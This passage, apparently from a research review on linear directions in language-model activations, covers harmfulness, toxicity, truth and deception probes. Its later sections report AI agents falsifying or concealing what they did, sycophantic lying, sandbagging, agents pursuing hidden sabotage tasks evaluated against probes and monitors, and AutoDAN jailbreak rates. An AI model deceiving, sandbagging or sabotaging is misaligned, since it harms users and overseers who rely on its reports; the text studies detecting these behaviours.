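Automatic clustering of the probes' weight vectors matched the dataset's broader types of harm no better than chance, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.0003, where 1 is a perfect match. The model may not separate harms the way the dataset does, but with only ten harmful prompts per probe, the differences between the probes could also be mostly noise.

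Shah and colleagues also ablated each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The mean AUROC fell only from about 0.97 to 0.96, and they suggest that each kind of harm may have further structure. But ablating a probe's direction can leave much of a concept readable even when the concept is a single vector, as the four-text example at the start showed.

On 100 harmful prompts, steering Llama with the dominant direction raised the share of safe responses from 89% to as much as 100% and lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen 2 7B, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering.

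It isn't clear how to reconcile this with Zhao and colleagues' results. Shah and colleagues got safer responses by subtracting the dominant direction, but subtracting Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction made a model judge a dangerous request to be harmless. This may be because singular value decomposition doesn't determine a direction's sign, so subtracting the dominant direction could mean adding harmfulness. If so, both results would suggest that making a request seem more harmful leads to safer responses.

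### Are the categories of harm separate?

In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions for seven kinds of harm, using 1,000 harmful prompts for each. They did this at 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, from random initial weights to the finished chat model. The directions never merged into one. Those for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and non-violent crime were fairly similar, the one for privacy was furthest from the rest, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between.

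All seven used safe prompts from Alpaca, and sharing safe prompts tends to make directions more similar, as it did for the 11 kinds of refusal. These directions still differed, which is evidence of real differences in the activations. But some of this structure was already present at initialisation, before the model had learned anything about harm. Even then, the directions separated harmful from safe prompts with a high AUROC.

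Wording was probably the cause. When Maruyama and colleagues had a language model reword the test prompts, the AUROC at early stages fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even in an untrained model with random weights. The untrained model scored close to chance only when the harmful and safe prompts had matching structure.

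A more basic difficulty affects both studies. If every harmful request contains a general harm component g and a topic component tₖ, comparing it with generic safe requests gives

dₖ = g + tₖ

The directions dₖ will then differ between fraud and violence even if harmfulness is exactly one vector. To control for topic, a researcher would need to compare requests to commit fraud with harmless requests about fraud, such as how to recognise it. If the directions still differed, that would be much better evidence that harmfulness has separate parts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* uses such matched pairs, but for harmfulness in general instead of for each category.

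In steering experiments on Olmo, adding a harm direction could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but subtracting one lowered it only modestly from a baseline of about 31%. Maruyama and colleagues interpret this as evidence that harmfulness is only one of the inputs to refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found partial overlap, with a common set of features involved in refusal and other features shared by several kinds of harm.

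### Toxicity from vectors to subspaces

Toxicity research has mostly studied the text that models write, not the requests they receive. Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of vectors that the model learned in training:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

Each vector's weight m depends on the text. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues used a toxicity probe to identify some of these vectors as toxic. In *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), Duan, Yin and colleagues removed the 500 most toxic vectors, but toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3 0.6B. They argue that the remaining vectors can still combine to produce toxic text. For example, a vector that normally promotes harmless words can promote swear words when its weight is negative.

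Their experiment shows that toxicity doesn't come from any small set of these vectors, but it doesn't rule out a single toxic direction, since thousands of vectors could each contribute a little in that direction.

Duan and colleagues propose a "global toxic subspace" that all layers share. They compared feed-forward outputs for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and extracted the main directions of difference in each layer. They kept the directions that most strongly promoted words on a list of bad words and combined them into a subspace. Removing it from the weights of Qwen3 8B lowered toxicity from 0.452 to 0.253. Removing a random subspace of the same size gave 0.462, so the reduction depended on which directions were removed.

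It is less clear how many distinct directions the subspace contains. An earlier paper, *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), reported that the five top-ranked directions in GPT-2 Medium, from five different layers, had cosines close to 1 with each other. That is almost a single direction, but the directions were ranked using a list of bad words, which favours directions that promote the same words. The 2026 paper finds lower cosines between some layers and concludes that there are several toxic directions, though noise could also lower the cosines. Better evidence for several directions is that removing more components reduced toxicity further in Qwen3 14B, although it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

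Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, instead looked for directions to which toxic output is most sensitive. They had models continue 2,000 prompts and identified the tokens that contributed most to a toxicity classifier's score. For each such token y, they computed the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in the last layer that raises this probability fastest. If the raw score of each possible token is a dot product w·h, this gradient is

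w_y − (P₁w₁ + P₂w₂ + …)

where w_y is the output vector for y and the bracket is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities P. The main directions among these gradients form the toxic subspace. It is therefore largely a subspace of toxic words, and may need several dimensions simply because the words differ.

Partly removing this subspace lowered toxicity from 50.39% to 31.39% in Mistral 7B, but only from 54.25% to 53.93% in GPT-2 Medium. Singh and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for this kind of control. That can't be the whole explanation, because DETOX, an earlier method that also removes toxic subspaces, reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Medium to 24.49%. The last layer may be the wrong place to intervene in that model.

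*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports finding no valid direction for toxicity. The researchers wanted to build a concept cone, like those for refusal, from ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,000 toxic and benign statements about minority groups. Ablating the difference-in-means direction stopped the model from refusing outright, but it still didn't write toxic text. Ablating a direction from a second method made the model's output unintelligible.

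These failures are weak evidence against a toxicity direction. Ablating a direction that represents toxic content should make toxic text harder to produce, not easier. The test would suit a direction that prevents a model from writing toxic text, which is closer to refusal. The loss of outright refusals suggests that the difference-in-means direction was partly of this kind.

### Insults, threats, identity attacks and obscenity

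Datasets often label these subtypes separately, but separate labels don't show that a model represents them separately. Duan and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on comments from the Jigsaw dataset, which have such labels, but the probe distinguished only toxic from non-toxic comments. Their main results, like those of Singh and colleagues, also combine all kinds of toxicity into one score. A method could therefore remove most swearing, leave most threats and still appear to reduce toxicity in general. The list of bad words makes this a particular concern for the global toxic subspace, because a threat such as "I know where you live" contains none.

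A few vectors in GPT-2 Medium may correspond to different subtypes of toxicity. One that Duan and colleagues classify as toxic promotes words such as "delusional" and "hypocritical", while another mainly promotes swear words. In Olmo, the direction for requests involving hate speech also differed from the one for requests involving violence, although topic and wording could explain this. Neither result shows that a model uses separate components for different subtypes.

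Comparing directions for the existing labels wouldn't settle the question either, because one comment can be both insulting and obscene. Suppose that insults and obscenity have perpendicular directions i and o of length 1, that 70% of insulting comments are also obscene, and that 70% of obscene comments are also insulting. Measured against comments that are neither, the difference-in-means direction would be i + 0.7o for insults and o + 0.7i for obscenity. The cosine similarity of these two directions is 1.4/1.49, or about 0.94, even though i and o are perpendicular.

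To test directly whether the subtypes of toxicity are separate inside the model, researchers could find a direction for each subtype using comments that belong only to that subtype, each paired with a non-toxic comment on the same topic. They could then ablate the directions one at a time and count insults, threats, identity attacks and obscenities separately in the model's output. If ablating the insult direction reduced insults but left threats unchanged, and ablating the threat direction did the reverse, the two would be separate inside the model and not only in the labels.

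## Truthfulness across domains

A false answer from a language model may be a lie or a mistake, and readers often can't tell which from the text alone. This is one reason researchers look for truthfulness in the activations. But "truthfulness" can mean that a statement is true, that the model believes it, or that the model is honest in asserting it, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the others.

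### Truth, belief and honesty

A statement is true if it fits the facts. A model believes it, in the sense that matters here, if the model represents it as true. An assertion is honest if it matches what the model believes. Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| Capital according to the model's belief | Model's answer | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
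| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2024) calls an output a lie only if it is false and the model demonstrably "knows" the truth. Under that definition, the last answer is not a lie, because it happens to be true.

Most studies of truth directions give a model ready-made statements and compare its activations on true and false ones. The statements are labeled by whether they are true, but a model that knows the facts also believes the true ones, so a probe could be detecting either truth or belief. These studies don't test honesty, because the model isn't asserting anything. Marks and Tegmark exclude cases such as a model that places Paris in Egypt because the user asked for a wrong answer. They also acknowledge that they can't use their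 simple statements to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

### A truth direction that fails on "not"

Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models sets of statements, each set on one topic such as the locations of cities, and recorded the activation at the end of each statement. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording could explain this transfer. A classifier given only the words scored 0.49, compared with 0.97 for the probes.

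The probes didn't simply detect plausible text either. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text therefore did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones in some datasets.

Marks and Tegmark also added truth directions to the model's activations on false Spanish translations and asked it to label them. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, but a direction for probable text scored 0.70. Truth and probability correlated at 0.95 in these translations, so the experiment can't fully separate the two.

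Such a direction may exist because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false statements along a line, which helped it predict the text that followed.

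Negation was an early problem for the idea of a single truth direction. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had shown that an earlier truth classifier, trained on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

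Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones.

Suppose that μ is zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2):

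| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The difference in means for the two affirmative statements is (2, 4). This direction separates those two statements but misclassifies both negated ones. Including the negated statements gives (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found nearly this pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. In Qwen3 32B, *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 for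 the general direction on both affirmative and negated statements.

It is debatable whether this makes truth two-dimensional. In the example, the second entry is positive whenever Paris appears with France, whether or not the statement contains "not". It could represent a close association between the two places, which is how Marks and Tegmark explained similar reversals in their data. On that reading, there is one truth direction and a separate feature that correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones.

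Bürger and colleagues looked for further dimensions in Llama 3 8B, using statements on six topics. They subtracted each topic's average activation, took the mean activations of true and false statements, and computed principal components. The first component explained about 60% of the variance for affirmative statements alone. When they included negated statements, the first two components together explained just over 60%. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no important third component.

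A 60% share still allows for differences between topics. If the six topics had equally long truth directions with the same cosine c between every pair, the first component's share would be (1 + 5c)/6, so 60% corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.52. After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that some features track truth within a single topic.

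### Layers, harder tasks and instructions

The relative strength of the two directions depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on their negations in layers 4 to 10 but worked well on them in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a transitional stage in the model's processing.

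More capable models may also handle negation more consistently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Better than chance is a lenient standard, and the 8B result comes from layer 12, when a later layer might have done better. Still, this is evidence that some failures come from the model and not from the probe's training method.

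In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" and, less well on some topics, by "or". They also worked on question answering. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and kept those that a probe classified as true, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. Based on the published percentages, the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. On another set of questions, false examples earlier in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probe seems to respond mainly to the final answer.

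Counting was much harder. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements. Most of the drop occurred as soon as the list had three cities. With two, the model can just check whether both are in the country. Results for arithmetic were similarly good with one operation but quickly got worse with two or three.

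These failures don't necessarily mean that truth has a separate direction for counting. The model may not have computed whether the statement is correct, in which case it has no representation of the statement's truth for a probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues argue that the 0.82 rules out a lack of ability as the cause of the failed transfer. But 0.82 is well short of perfect, and they didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers.

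Vicidomini's results bear on this question because they include a measure of what the model knows. He compared one direction, the strongest direction of difference within pairs of true and false statements, with a logistic regression probe:

| Statements | AUROC of the strongest direction | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model could reproduce | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| A set in which it could reproduce about 32% of facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
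| A mixture of that set and another | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini interprets the gap between the columns as a sign that truth needs more dimensions when knowledge is poor or the material is mixed. However, a linear probe also scores activations along a single direction. The results show that, for mixed material, another direction does much better than the strongest direction of difference.

Adding instructions to the prompt also changed the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the new directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to the old ones. At some layers, the old probes also failed to classify the new activations. The change depended on "Answer:", since the directions stayed close to the originals when only the question was added. Putting an irrelevant sentence before the statement and "Answer:"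 after it also changed the directions, but less. Part of the change may therefore come from reading the activation when the model is about to reply rather than just after a statement.

The instruction also helped probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transfer to simple facts. They transferred only weakly without it, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Asking the model to judge correctness seems to make some truth signals more similar, although it didn't help with counting in this model.

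### Five types of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues varied the type of truth instead of the difficulty of the task. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and five types of statement:

| Type | Example of a true or acceptable case |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
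| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

A language model other than the one being studied wrote all the statements except the ethical ones. The researchers presented the factual, logical and fictional statements as the studied model's replies to a request for a fact, although it had not generated them. For ethics, the reply was a judgment about whether an action was wrong.

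They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or mathematics question to find out what it believed. They then asked again, adding the biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. The honest controls had the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer. The model lied in this way on only 8.5% of questions.

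For expectation-inverted lying, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects false statements, so true statements count as lies in the dataset. This is a debatable use of "lie", but it separates factual truth from what the user expects.

Probes trained on any one of the five types worked well on the others. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also transferred to some earlier tests of deception, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best probe trained on one dataset.

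The probes scored 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying, which is near chance. A probe that tracked factual truth regardless of the instruction should have scored close to 0, because the labels are reversed, while one that tracked whether the model was meeting the user's expectations should have scored close to 1. The result fits neither, so the instruction to be dishonest must have changed the signal that the probes relied on.

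The Mahalanobis cosine, which is the correlation between two probes' scores, accounted for 98% of the variation in the AUROC of this transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. But calculating it for a new domain requires a probe trained on labelled examples from that domain. It therefore explains why a probe transfers, but researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will fail on a kind of lie for which they have no labelled examples.

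Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seems to have increased the separation between sycophantic lying and other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on the four types other than ethics had these AUROCs on sycophantic lying:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the researchers restricted the probes' weights more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't test this, because post-training changes many other things that could make a model agree with its user. Transfer was also far from perfect in the base models, so post-training can't be the only cause of the separation.

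### What transfer and joint training can show

A general truth direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly. In the Paris example, the direction learned from affirmative statements fails completely on negated ones, even though (1, 0) works for both. Training on only one kind of statement gives no reason to prefer (1, 0), because the second entry is just as useful there and varies more. Similarly, a probe trained only on sycophantic lies can rely on features specific to sycophancy and miss a signal common to all lies.

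Successful joint training doesn't show that truthfulness is one-dimensional either. Suppose that a model handles three domains and represents truth in each with a separate entry of the activation:

| Domain | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Fiction | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Agreement with users | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) |

A probe trained on one domain gives every statement in the other two a score of zero, so its AUROC there is 0.5. But a probe with weights (1, 1, 1) classifies all three domains perfectly by adding up three unrelated signals.

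Ying and colleagues' joint probe is therefore good evidence that truthfulness can be read from one direction across the domains they tested, which is most of claim (b), but weak evidence that the domains have anything in common. Transfer between separately trained probes is better evidence of that, because there would be no transfer in this example. Judging by transfer, the five types of truth share a good deal, but their connection to the two kinds of lie is much less certain.

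### Isolating general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions form a spectrum, from general ones that work in every domain to specific ones that work in only one. To isolate the two ends, they first trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes on what was left. They then did the same for groups of related domains, and finally trained probes on single domains using the remaining activations.

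The first five directions were all perpendicular to each other, and each had high accuracy in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about concealing insider trading. The directions from the last stage mostly worked well in their own domain and were close to chance elsewhere. An ordinary probe trained on one domain would mix the general and domain-specific directions.

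The five general directions need not represent five shared components. If each domain had five truth features of its own, five perpendicular directions could each sum one feature from each domain, and all five would separate true from false in every domain. The domain-specific directions are stronger evidence against a single shared truth vector, because it is unclear why directions that work in only one domain would remain if truth were represented that way.

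A second experiment erased the information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. Their performance fell to chance on the erased type, but probes trained on each of the other types still classified that type perfectly. If the mean activations of true and false statements had differed by exactly the same vector in every type, erasing it for one type would have removed it from all of them. The experiment therefore rules out a strict single direction. It doesn't show how far apart the directions are, since even a small remaining difference can support an accurate probe if the activations vary little along it.

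After the erasure, some probes still transferred to certain domains but failed on others. When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, it assigned the most importance to subspaces shared by three to six domains. Many truth directions may therefore be shared by several domains but not all.

### Steering answers about facts

A general direction can be useful for detecting truthfulness but poor for steering a model towards it. Ying and colleagues tested steering in Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as the names of two people. Steering with fourteen domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

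These effects are small, equivalent to multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were largest where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability, so steering mostly changed the model's confidence rather than correcting its mistakes. The test also favoured directions from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes the factual and sycophancy-specific directions.

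In the example with three domains, a push of length 1 along the general direction (1, 1, 1) moves each truth signal by only 0.58, and with ten separate domains this would fall to 0.32. The rest of the push affects signals that are irrelevant to the question. This could explain why a general direction steers weakly, but not why it makes answers worse.

*From Directions to Cones* reports that many directions can control a model's judgement of simple facts. The researchers asked models to say "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, animals and chemical elements. They then searched for cones of directions like those found for refusal. Adding a direction from the cone should make the model accept false statements, and ablating it should make the model reject true ones. The percentages below show how often ablation made a model reject a true statement it had accepted, averaged over directions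 sampled from each cone.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The researchers conclude that truth has a richer structure than one direction. As with refusal, the directions in a wide cone could still all affect a single decision. The researchers also cite low cosines with the difference-in-means direction, which in Gemma 2 9B were at most 0.23 for the first vector of each cone and a few billionths for the others. Two random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The cosines of a few billionths are so far below this that they almost certainly come from the search procedure,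 so they aren't evidence about how the model represents truth.

A simpler explanation than a truth cone is that the directions make the model more likely to say "Yes" to any statement. Adding such a direction would also make the model accept false statements, and ablating it could make the model reject true ones. The researchers could test this by asking the model whether each statement is false. Adding a truth direction should then produce "No", while adding an agreement direction should still produce "Yes".

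## Deception and sycophancy

People can deceive without saying anything false, for example by leaving out a key fact, so even a perfect truthfulness probe would miss some deception. Researchers have sorted deception by language models into types and tested whether the types differ in the models' activations. They have done the same for sycophancy, which is flattery of the user or excessive agreement.

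### Types of deception

| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, or falsification | States something it knows to be false | Reports that it deleted all the emails when it deleted none |
| Omission, or concealment | Leaves out a fact that it knows and the user needs | Reports the songs it added to a playlist but not the removals it skipped |
| Equivocation | Uses evasive wording about a known problem | Says that a refund "should be on its way" after the request failed |
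| Sandbagging | Deliberately performs below its ability | Gives wrong answers in a test of dangerous knowledge |

The first two examples are real. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out everyday tasks under pressures such as a conflicting order or a broken tool, then compared each model's report with the record of what it had done. Of the 414 deceptive trials they could assign to a type, 343 were falsification, 69 were concealment and 2 were equivocation.

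Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts from Gemini models through another model and trained a probe on its activations for each of three types of deception. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, and the three probes together had an AUROC of 0.943. But 37 of the 39 deceptive transcripts in the combined test involved falsification, so the combined result provides little evidence about the other two types. The activations came from a model that was only reading the transcripts, so they can't show how the Gemini models represented their own deception.

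Another distinction is between instructed deception, where the model is told to deceive, and spontaneous deception, where it has at most an incentive to do so. Instructed deception is easier to study because researchers can use the instruction as the label, but spontaneous deception is more worrying in deployed models.

### Probes for particular types

The standard deception probe is trained on pairs of examples like those Zou and colleagues used, in which the same factual statement follows a prompt asking for honesty in one and deception in the other. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a probe on ten datasets of deception by Gemma 2 9B. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. It was highest for a game in which the prompt told the model to mislead the user, and lowest for questions that pressured the model to contradict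 facts it had learned.

The wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies. The best single probe raised the average AUROC to 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. A concealment prompt worked best for sandbagging, but it raised the AUROC only from 0.518 to 0.657.

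Choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results would raise the average even if the types made no difference. To check for this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each type. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, where about three would be expected by chance. So matching the probe to the type helps, but a probe for another type often works better.

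The 16 types of deception do not correspond to 16 separate directions either. Natarajan and colleagues correlated the probes' scores across all the texts. Six probes, including those for white lies, exaggeration and forgery, correlated with one another at 0.85 on average. Another six, including those for concealment and overt lies, averaged 0.53. This comes close to a factor analysis in which the probes are the tests and the texts are the people taking them, but the researchers grouped the probes by clustering and didn't test whether one factor could explain the correlations. They also trained all the probes on the same factual statements, which may have made the scores more alike.

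In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) added examples of fabrication, exaggeration, omission or all three to a standard training set for probes. They tested the probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced themselves. The table shows which addition worked best at each of two depths in Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters.

| Lie in the test | Best at 20% depth | Best at 66% depth |
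|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | No addition | No addition |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | Fabrication | Omission |
| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | Omission | Omission |

The mixture of all three was never the best. Moustafa and colleagues did not check whether the differences were statistically significant, and all four tests involve explicit false statements, so none measures how well a probe detects omission. The results show that a probe depends on the lies it was trained on, but they are weak evidence that fabrication and omission have separate directions.

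### Pretending not to know

On the last test in the table, five kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents fabrication and false denials of knowledge in opposite ways. But the wording of the answers may be enough to explain the low AUROCs. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B's version of this test, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A probe that detected only denials would have an AUROC of 0.916 if it classed them as lies and 0.084 if it classed them as honest.

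Al Zami and colleagues compared persona directions with a knowledge direction. To get the persona directions, they had the model play deceptive and honest characters and subtracted the mean activations. For the knowledge direction, they asked the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denial into every reply. This direction is the difference in mean activations between the two sets, so the wording of the reply can't affect it.

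To control for wording in the test as well, they compared lies with honest denials that used the same words, or nearly the same words for Gemma. They also measured how well random directions did.

| Model | 97.5th percentile of random directions | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
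| Gemma | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

Some random directions did quite well because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions and so differed in topic. The knowledge direction did clearly better than the random directions in two models and slightly better in a third. Gemma's result rests on only 34 lies. Averaged over all five kinds of lie available for Llama, a persona direction did better (0.899) than the knowledge direction (0.825), but the persona direction mostly lost its advantage over random directions for identical denials.

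A model that knows an answer is lying if it denies knowing it and honest if it says it knows. If a model sometimes pretends not to know and sometimes claims to know when it doesn't, no weighted sum of "knows the answer" and "claims to know it" can separate all the lies from all the honest replies. Claim (b) would then fail for these two features, as it did in Model 3 at the start, unless the model also represented the mismatch between them.

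### Deception with and without an instruction

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that each contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and a second model judged whether it had deceived.

Across the answer tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. Each setting had its own honest answers, so a shared comparison group can't explain the similarity. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. On spontaneous deception, the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous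 deception.

Classifiers that distinguished between types of deception transferred much worse from instructed to spontaneous answers. They recognised 99.5% of honest answers but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. This may be partly a threshold problem. Luikham suggests that instructed deception produces a stronger signal in the activations. If so, a threshold learned from it would be too high for spontaneous deception, even if the direction were right.

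At the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer, the directions from the two settings were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Yet adding directions from this token increased deception in both settings. The instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, and the spontaneous direction raised the omission score on honest instructed prompts from 1 to 81. Luikham measured these cosines at layer 35 and steered at layers 19 to 32, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that nearly perpendicular directions can have much the same effect.

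### Training on 153,000 examples

The failures so far might come from narrow training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built the FIBS dataset of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including deception games, lies under pressure and false reports about tool use. They trained probes on 152,980 of these conversations to detect statements that contradict something established earlier in the conversation.

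They then tested the probes on agents with a hidden harmful task alongside their official one. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of these tasks, slightly above the best monitors given only the agents' actions (0.977 and 0.976). All the probes were much weaker on the smallest models.

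The simplest probe was linear. It used one direction for each of six layers and averaged over the layers. On most of the larger models, it scored within 0.05 of probes that could combine many tokens and layers in complex ways. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89 and the most complex probes scored 0.98.

On held-out FIBS conversations, linear probes on the largest Qwen 3.5 model averaged 0.925, small neural networks given the same activations averaged 0.956, and a larger network given many tokens and layers averaged 0.998. One direction per layer therefore captures much, but not all, of what separates these falsehoods from honest statements.

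A probe trained on broad data may have found a component common to all kinds of deception, or it may just add up unrelated signals, as in the earlier example with three domains of truth. Testing the probe on a new kind of deception can distinguish the two, since a probe that only adds up familiar signals would have nothing to detect there.

The sabotage tests are new in this sense, so they count in favour of a common component. Al Zami and colleagues also found some evidence for one in Llama. Probes trained on a single dataset of lies averaged 0.732 on the other datasets, while probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Excluding the test about denying hazardous knowledge raised the five-dataset average to 0.915.

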